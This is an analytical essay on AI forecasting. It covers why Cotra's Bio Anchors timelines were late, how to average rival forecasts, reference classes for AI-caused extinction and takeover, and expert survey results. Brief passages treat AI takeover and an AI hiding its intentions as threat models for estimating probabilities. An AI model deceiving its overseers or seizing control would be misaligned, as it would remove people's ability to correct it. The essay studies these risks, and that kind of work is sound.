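In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander asks why Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about twenty years later than the dates people now consider likely. He is comparing her forecast with newer expectations. Nobody can score it against the outcome yet, since transformative AI doesn't exist and she gave it an 8% chance of arriving by 2030.

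He concludes that the anchors and their weights were not the main cause. Cotra and Davidson assumed that effective computation, the amount available for training adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year. John Crox, who reviewed Davidson's later work in 2025 using Epoch AI's data, put the actual growth at 10.7-fold. Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient.

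A rough calculation supports Alexander. Cotra's central requirement was about twelve factors of ten above GPT-3. At 3.6-fold growth a year from 2020, developers would cover that distance in about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold in about 12. Correcting only the algorithmic figure gives 13 years. (Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow.)

Changing the weights could not easily have had the same effect. At 3.6-fold growth, developers would reach only about 10^28.6 operations by 2030. To get a median of 2030, Cotra would have had to give most of the weight to the lifetime anchor, which had 5%. In 2022, Alexander weighted five anchors equally, dropped the sixth and made the spending and price assumptions more pessimistic, but the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

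He adds that removing every anchor except the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors cancel out. He leaves open whether this happened because the method works or by luck. The spread between anchors also matters less when computation grows faster. The lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take 23 years to cross if computation grew 3.6-fold a year but only 13 years if it grew 10.7-fold.

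Events since 2020 also bear on the weights. At the faster growth rate, effective computation passed the lifetime anchor's 10^28 operations around 2025, but no transformative AI appeared. Alexander considers the shortest horizon ruled out as well. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has found that they already handle tasks lasting hours. If a forecaster removes both anchors and rescales the other weights, the medium horizon's weight rises from 30% to 40%, and the median still falls within that horizon.

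Alexander also suggests that all three horizons may be wrong by at least a factor of ten, because AI Futures Project guessed that AI needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself. This criticism assumes the anchors are single points at seconds, hours and years, but Epoch AI describes them as ranges, and a few weeks falls within the long-horizon range.

The mistake about algorithms came from a non-biological analogue. Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She used a lower rate in her model because she thought progress was easier on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. According to Alexander, later research found that progress was slower on easy tasks such as AlexNet's, where researchers had already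 found the simplest improvements. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model.

Cotra used six analogues to estimate the computation needed, with some probability held in reserve, but she assumed a single growth path for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made a similar criticism before the new data came in. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. If Cotra had given 80% probability to growth of 3.6-fold a year and 20% to 10.7-fold, and transformative AI required a trillionfold increase, she would have found a 20% chance of it arriving by about 2032. Blending the two rates by averaging their logarithms with the same weights would have given a single date of 2038, which hides the chance of an early arrival almost as much as her original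 assumption did.

Yudkowsky had criticised the forecast because he distrusted the anchors altogether. He expected researchers to find a new approach to AI if the current one was going to take until the 2050s. Since either approach would be enough, having both implies an earlier date than either alone. Alexander thinks that no such new approach has appeared and that the existing one progressed faster than forecast. He still credits Yudkowsky with being right that AI would come before 2050, although that is also still a forecast.

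### Forecasts in 2026

According to Alexander, estimates in the 2026 debate range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and later dates come mainly from people who expect the current approach to AI to fail. This is his impression from following the debate closely, and he cites no survey. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Davidson's 2023 version of her model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. Crox replaced its inputs with Epoch AI's figures and got 2030.

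These dates refer to different events. Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can match people at cognitive tasks at a competitive price, even if hardly anyone has started using it. AI Futures Project's guess about horizons was about an earlier stage, when AI begins to contribute seriously to its own improvement. One person could expect that stage in 2029, AGI in 2032 and a transformed economy in 2045 without contradiction.

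The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, described earlier, instead asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. An expert who expects AGI in 2033 could still doubt that AI will matter as much as agriculture by 2040, because firms and governments may need decades to make full use of it. Averaging that expert's 2040s date for large effects with a colleague's 2030 date for AGI would not produce a meaningful forecast of either event.

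Forecasters should therefore agree on one event before they combine their dates. If they use Davidson's definition, they would all estimate when AI will first do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. This will remove some of their disagreement. The rest is largely about whether current methods will be enough.

### A date that neither camp expects

Suppose two camps disagree about when AGI will arrive (the figures here are invented). One thinks current methods will lead to AGI and expects it in 2032, with a standard deviation of 2 years. The other thinks researchers will first need a fundamentally new approach and expects AGI in 2064, with a standard deviation of 10 years. A government gives each camp a 50% chance of being right.

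The date halfway between the two forecasts is 2048. Averaging their quantiles gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives within five years of that date, while mixing them gives only 6%. The first camp considers a date that late practically impossible, and the second considers it unlikely.

The mixture's median, 2037, is no better as a guide. Both camps also consider that year very unlikely, and the median is sensitive to small changes in the weights. Raising the first camp's weight from 50% to 55% moves the median to 2035, and lowering it to 45% moves the median to 2051. The mean moves by less than two years in either case. The government would learn more from the chance of AGI by several dates, such as 50% by 2040 and 54% by 2050, together with an explanation of why the chance barely rises between them.

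A commenter on Cotra's post complained about a similar habit of taking one date from her model and another from extrapolating world economic output, then reporting their average. The commenter wanted everyone to start from Cotra's framework and change its inputs instead. That is good advice when people disagree about an input, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, because they can then argue about the evidence for it. It is less useful to someone who thinks no amount of computation will be enough without a new idea, because they could only represent that view in the framework by making the computation requirement enormous.

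As time passes, we will learn more about which camp is right, just as the weights changed over time in Davidson's example. If AGI has not arrived by 2032, the probability that the first camp is right falls from 50% to 33%, because half of its forecast was for an earlier date. If AGI has still not arrived by 2036, that probability falls to 2%, and the mixture's median moves to about 2064. The quantile average would still be centred on 2048, even though there would be little reason left to expect AGI before the 2060s.

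## How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe

Some forecasters care about when AGI will arrive mainly because they think it could kill everyone. No AI has caused such a catastrophe, so forecasters who want a historical starting point have to use other dangers. The available precedents imply probabilities that differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and the choice of averaging method can change the combined forecast a hundredfold.

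### Reference classes for extinction

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for estimating the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction. For each class, it gives a weighted arithmetic mean and a weighted geometric mean, which is more sensitive to very small probabilities. The table shows the results for the first fifty years after such an AI appears.

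| Reference class | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species displaced by a more capable one | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Threatening inventions | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Serious defects in products | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Current AI systems | 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Known extinction risks | 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

The species class starts with the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. Half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out, along with 67% of their genera (groups of related species). But humans may be exceptional, since Freitas-Groff knows of no other ape or primate that has caused extinctions. He therefore also includes each figure divided by 8, the number of great ape species, and by 450, the number of primate species. Dividing 50% by 8 gives 6.25%, the mean of a mixture in which AI has a one-in-eight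 chance of being as destructive as humans and is otherwise harmless. The class also includes mammals that people brought to islands, where each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

He then estimates how much of this damage would happen within fifty years. Humans took tens of thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna, but an AI might act much faster. He again mixes two possibilities, giving each half the weight. In one, AI moves at a biological pace and would cause almost no extinctions within fifty years. In the other, its computing power sets the pace and all the extinctions would happen in that time. Equal weights should roughly halve the arithmetic mean, but in his figures it falls by only a quarter, from 8.91% over the new species' whole lifetime to 6.69% over fifty years.

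For threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those that people at the time could reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did. He starts with a standard prior that acts like half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary safe invention, so after n safe inventions the estimated chance for the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1)

Grouping inventions into nine broad categories gives an estimate of 5%, while counting about 80 inventions separately gives 0.6%. Laplace's rule, which Davidson considered for AI timelines, would have given 9% for the nine categories. The prior largely determines the result because the record contains no extinctions. Freitas-Groff treats this class as giving an upper bound. He also calculates how high the true risk could be without making the safe record very surprising. Even if each category carried a 40% risk,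 there would be a 1% chance that all nine turned out safe.

The known extinction risks include asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Freitas-Groff used estimates of these risks that have some empirical basis, such as how often large asteroids hit the Earth. He suspects that they are too low as a guide to AI, because an AI with goals, unlike an asteroid, might pursue the last survivors. On the other hand, researchers have not established that AI could kill everyone, as they have for a large enough asteroid.

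He considers the other two classes much less informative. Rates in the product class range from 58.5%, the share of car models recalled within fifty years, to the tiny chance of dying from recalled meat. The estimates for current AI systems come from curves fitted to the few deaths linked to AI and extended to eight billion deaths. None of the curves passed a goodness-of-fit test.

He gives the most weight to the species class, followed by known extinction risks. Across different ways of combining the classes, his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means of about 0.03% and 4%. He calls the work rough and subjective and invites readers to change the weights. His summary gives means of 6.69% and 0.524% for the species class, but his detailed section gives 8.24% and 0.907%.

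The species analogue can be read in several ways. Humans killed off 62–80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff compares this with the worry that AI may improve too suddenly for people to adapt. A reader of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* proposed other human species as an analogue, such as those that disappeared after *Homo sapiens* arrived, because they competed with *Homo sapiens* for the same resources more directly than mammoths did. Freitas-Groff agreed. He found the base rate very unclear but probably similar to that of the species class, so he raised that class's weight.

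### Control without extinction

Besides the risk of extinction, Freitas-Groff estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI would control. His reference classes were the land and animals that humans have taken over, the power of governments and companies, the share of work that AI could automate, and the inventions that transformed society. The resulting estimates range from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% and 26%. He was surprised at how much higher they were than his estimates for extinction.

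The 26%, a geometric mean for the first fifty years, appears to be a mistake. His geometric mean for AI's eventual control is 3.3%, and no class has a fifty-year figure higher than its eventual one, so the combined fifty-year figure can't be higher either. The arithmetic mean of 16% doesn't have this problem and is still about four times the arithmetic mean for extinction.

These percentages also mix two kinds of quantity. The figure for governments is the share of resources they hold, while the figure for inventions is the probability that one transforms the world. A forecast that AI will certainly control 16% of resources has the same mean as a forecast with a 16% chance that it will control everything. But people could live comfortably if AI controlled 16% of resources, whereas they might never recover if it controlled everything.

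### Two ways to average a probability

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p/(1 − p). If analogue i gives a catastrophe the probability p_i, the arithmetic mean is

p = Σ w_i p_i

Freitas-Groff calculates his geometric means from the odds instead:

p/(1 − p) = Π (p_i/(1 − p_i))^w_i

Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result.

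Suppose one analogue implies a 10% chance of catastrophe and another implies 0.01%, and a forecaster weights them equally. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is about 5%. The geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 9 and 1 to 9,999, is about 1 to 300, or 0.3%.

The arithmetic mean is the mixture's answer. If each analogue has a 50% chance of being the right guide, half of the 10% and half of the 0.01% add up to 5%. The geometric mean is a compromise between the two estimates, because its odds are 33 times lower than the first analogue's and 33 times higher than the second's. It is therefore a blend on the scale of log odds. (Blending the probabilities themselves also gives 5%, so for a single event the mixture and that blend are indistinguishable.)

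Very small estimates barely affect the arithmetic mean but can greatly reduce the geometric mean. If the second analogue's estimate were one in a trillion instead of one in 10,000, the arithmetic mean would still be 5%, but the geometric mean would fall to about one in 3 million. Freitas-Groff's known risks include the collapse of the vacuum of space, with a yearly probability of 10^-660. With equal weights, it would reduce the geometric mean of all sixteen yearly risks from about 10^-7 to 10^-48. He avoids this because his tables count the entry as zero, and he replaces zeros with the next smallest value.

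For the class of current AI systems, that replacement oddly makes the geometric mean in the table larger than the arithmetic mean. Nine of the twelve fitted curves for this class gave a probability of zero, and those zeros are included in the arithmetic mean but not in the geometric mean.

### The case for averaging log odds

Freitas-Groff cites the researcher Jaime Sevilla, who argued in 2021 that forecasters should average log odds by default. Sevilla's main evidence was a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, which combined the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. Averaging log odds was more accurate than averaging probabilities or taking the median. It also did better, though by a small margin, in a later check on about 850 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus.

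Sevilla also argued that the arithmetic mean wastes information. If an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it 1 in 1,000, the mean is 5.05%. If the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead, the mean is 5.005%. The insider may have had good reason to be ten times more confident, but the mean barely changes. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 1.0% in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

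His theoretical argument supposes that everyone agrees a new discovery multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. A forecaster who averages log odds gets the same result whether she updates each estimate and then averages, or averages first and then updates. In the example of 10% and 0.01%, she gets 3.2% both ways. If she uses arithmetic means of the probabilities with fixed weights, she gets 26% when she updates first and 35% when she averages first.

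But a forecaster who uses a mixture should revise her weights after the discovery. The discovery was more likely under the analogue that gave catastrophe a 10% chance, so Bayes' rule raises that analogue's weight from 50% to 65%. She then gets 35% in either order. The arithmetic mean therefore also has the property that Sevilla admired when the weights are probabilities and she revises them.

The best way to average forecasts also depends on how people score them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman 2024) links averaging methods to scoring methods. One common score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. The table applies this score to the same two estimates.

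| Forecast | Score if catastrophe happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two estimates, picked at random | 5.76 on average | 0.053 on average |
| Log-odds average (0.3%) | 5.71 | 0.003 |
| Arithmetic mean (5%) | 2.99 | 0.051 |

Averaging log odds improves on a random pick by 0.049 whether or not the catastrophe happens, and no other forecast can guarantee a larger improvement. The arithmetic mean improves the score by only 0.001 if there is no catastrophe, but by 2.8 if there is one. With squared-error scoring instead, the arithmetic mean guarantees the largest improvement.

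### Rival hypotheses about AI risk

Sevilla's evidence comes from people who had all considered the same question and could have taken one another's arguments into account. Historical analogues are different. The megafauna figure, for example, leaves out everything we know about asteroids and inventions. Sevilla later recommended the arithmetic mean for models that make mutually exclusive assumptions.

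*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean more generally. It points out that averaging log odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The log-odds average is 32.5% for each event, for a total of 97.5%. A commenter suggested scaling the figures so that they total 100%, but then the probability of the first event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

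The essay also points out that one mistaken estimate can move an arithmetic mean by no more than its weight, but can move a log-odds average almost without limit. A careless calculation that puts the risk from AI at one in a trillion could therefore lead a government to do nothing. If a precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe and cost 1% of the loss the catastrophe would be expected to cause, it would be worth taking at a 5% risk but not at 0.3%.

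Commenters gave examples that count against the arithmetic mean. Suppose nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket seem well worth buying. The error is in giving the tenth person's claim a weight of 10%. Anyone who understands lotteries would give it far less, and the mixture would then produce a sensible answer. An AI forecaster makes the same error by including a frightening analogue at equal weight just because someone mentioned it.

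Another commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated forecasters who watch the same evidence build up but stop at different, unknown times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities, so averaging log odds does better than averaging probabilities. This could describe several AI researchers who have read different amounts of the same literature, but not historical analogues such as mammoths and asteroids.

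Neither average is right when forecasters have independent evidence. The essay gives the example of two experts who both start at 50% and then find separate evidence that lowers their estimates to 25%. Each expert's evidence is 3 to 1 against, which combines to 9 to 1 against, so the right estimate is 10%. If they had started at 10% and each moved up to 25%, the right estimate would be 50%. Both averages give 25% in both cases.

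### Risk that accumulates over years

Mixing the analogues gave a higher risk than blending their log odds, but it can give a lower risk than blending their yearly rates. Suppose one analogue implies a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, another implies 0.01%, and the forecaster considers them equally likely. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, under the first analogue and 0.5% under the second. Mixing averages these two chances to get 32%. Blending averages the yearly rates first, which gives 1.005% a year, or 40% over fifty years.

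Blending the rates first gives a yearly risk of 1.005%, which implies a 40% chance of catastrophe over fifty years. This is higher than the mixture's figure because the chance of surviving fifty years curves upward as a function of the yearly rate, an example of Jensen's inequality. The gap widens with time, and over 500 years the blend gives a 99% chance of catastrophe. The mixture gives only 52%, because it still includes a nearly even chance that the yearly risk is tiny.

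The blended risk also depends on the scale used for averaging. Averaging the log odds of the yearly rates gives 0.14% a year, or 7% over fifty years, while averaging the log odds of the two fifty-year risks gives 9%. Both are below the mixture's 32%, but the same analogues and weights produce a blend above it on another scale.

The difference also affects what the forecaster learns from each year without a catastrophe. After twenty such years, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the rate is 2% from 50% to 40%.

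| Safe years so far | Probability of the 2% rate | Mixture's risk over the next 50 years | Blend's risk over the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32% | 40% |
| 20 | 40% | 26% | 40% |
| 50 | 27% | 17% | 40% |
| 100 | 12% | 8% | 40% |

The blend's forecast never changes, because it treats 1.005% as the known yearly risk. That would be reasonable if, for example, the danger came partly from accidents and partly from misuse and she had measured both, but not if she is unsure which analogue applies.

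Freitas-Groff noticed a similar effect with AI systems instead of years. If each new system brings its own independent risk, the total risk grows with the number of systems. His estimates under that assumption were 10 to 100 times higher than when he assumed a single risk from inventing superhuman AI. With 100 systems that each carry a 0.1% risk, the total is 9.5% if the risks are independent, but 0.1% if the systems are either all safe or all dangerous.

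### A danger level that only one analogue reaches

Blending trajectories can remove the risk from a forecast completely. In an invented example, AI is harmless while it runs less than half of the economy but brings a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe above that level. On the fast trajectory, AI's share rises by 4 percentage points a year and levels off at 80%. On the slow trajectory, it rises by 0.4 points a year and levels off at 10%.

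The fast course passes the danger level after 12.5 years and stays above it, so its chance of catastrophe within fifty years is 53%. The slow course never reaches that level. If the two are equally likely, the mixture gives a 27% chance of catastrophe. The equal-weight blend levels off at 45% of the economy, just below the danger level, so it implies no risk.

If the danger level were 30% instead, the blend would cross it in year 13.6 and give a 52% chance of catastrophe, while the mixture would give 29%. As in the retraining programme example, the blend's estimate can be too high or too low, and here nobody has measured the danger level.

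### What a safe record proves

The calculation with twenty safe years treats survival as ordinary evidence. But if a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be left to do the calculation, so every forecaster who looks back will find that humanity survived, however high the risk was. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Some people conclude that a safe record is no evidence about the risk, in which case the probability of the 2% rate should stay at 50%.

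The philosopher John Leslie answered a similar argument with the story of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but his survival is still strong evidence that they missed on purpose, because they would almost certainly have killed him if they had tried. A forecaster who was alive before the dangerous AI appeared is in much the same position. She could have predicted a 67% chance of surviving twenty years under the high rate and a 99.8% chance under the low one, so if she survives, she should shift weight toward the low rate.

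The objection is stronger for risks that predate humans. Intelligent life took billions of years to evolve on Earth, so any observers here would find that no asteroid had sterilised the planet in that time, even if most planets like ours suffer that fate. This long safe record may therefore lead us to underestimate natural risks. Freitas-Groff raises this problem for his class of known extinction risks, but notes that nuclear war, engineered diseases and other recent dangers are too new for it to matter much.

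A different selection effect may bias the estimate from the species class upwards. Only a species that came to dominate its planet would write a history of extinctions, so any such history will include at least one capable species that was very destructive. Dividing the human figures by the number of ape or primate species partly corrects for this.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by looking at smaller disasters, which people would survive to record. Suppose the analogue with the 2% rate also implies an AI accident that kills a million people every five years on average, while the other implies almost none. Under the first analogue, the probability of twenty years without such an accident would be only 1.8%. Observing those twenty years would therefore lower the weight on that analogue from 50% to about 2%, whereas survival alone would lower it only to 40%. But this assumes that small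 disasters come before large ones. People who fear an AI that hides its intentions expect few warnings, so under their hypothesis twenty years without an accident would be much weaker evidence.

### What forecasters expect

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts debated threats to humanity for several months. The table shows the median forecasts for AI by 2100 from the superforecasters and from the experts who specialised in AI. "Catastrophe" means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

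| | Extinction caused by AI | Catastrophe caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.1% |
| AI experts | 3% | 12% |

Weighted equally, the two extinction forecasts have an arithmetic mean of 1.7% and a log-odds average of 1.1%. The choice of average matters little because the two medians differ by only a factor of eight.

The choice of averaging method matters more in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), for which Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The arithmetic mean of these two medians is 10%, while the log-odds average is 1.7%.

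AI researchers as a whole fall between the two groups. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within the next hundred years at a median of 5% and a mean of about 14%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large probabilities. The question is broader than the tournament's because it includes outcomes in which people survive but lose control.

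Differences in analogues could explain much of this disagreement. A forecaster could mix just two of Freitas-Groff's classes: displaced species, with an arithmetic mean of 6.69%, and known extinction risks, with an arithmetic mean of 0.00539%. A 6% weight on displaced species gives the superforecasters' 0.38%, and a 45% weight gives the AI experts' 3%. The comparison is loose because his figures cover the fifty years after superhuman AI appears, while the tournament's deadline was 2100.

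The written reasons fit this account only in part. Forecasters with low estimates often stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people on remote islands, which is also Freitas-Groff's reason for comparing AI with other extinction threats. Those with high estimates relied more on arguments about how AI might work, such as the difficulty of giving it safe goals, than on any historical case. In the later project, the sceptics relied more on the fact that the world has usually changed slowly. Forecasters in the tournament were not asked to list their analogues and weights, so the results can't show how much of the gap comes from different precedents and how much from different views of the technology.

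The two camps in that project disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years was 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group. Much of their dispute was therefore about speed. Freitas-Groff settled the same question by giving equal weights to a biological and a computational pace.

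Debate barely changed either camp's views, even though the tournament offered prizes for persuasive explanations. If the disagreement were mostly random error, people should have moved towards one another as they debated. Their failure to do so suggests that they hold rival hypotheses, which favours the arithmetic mean, though stubbornness could also explain it.

Past accuracy doesn't show which camp deserves more weight. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI systems did that July. People who were more accurate on the short-term questions did not give systematically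 higher or lower estimates of the risk of extinction.
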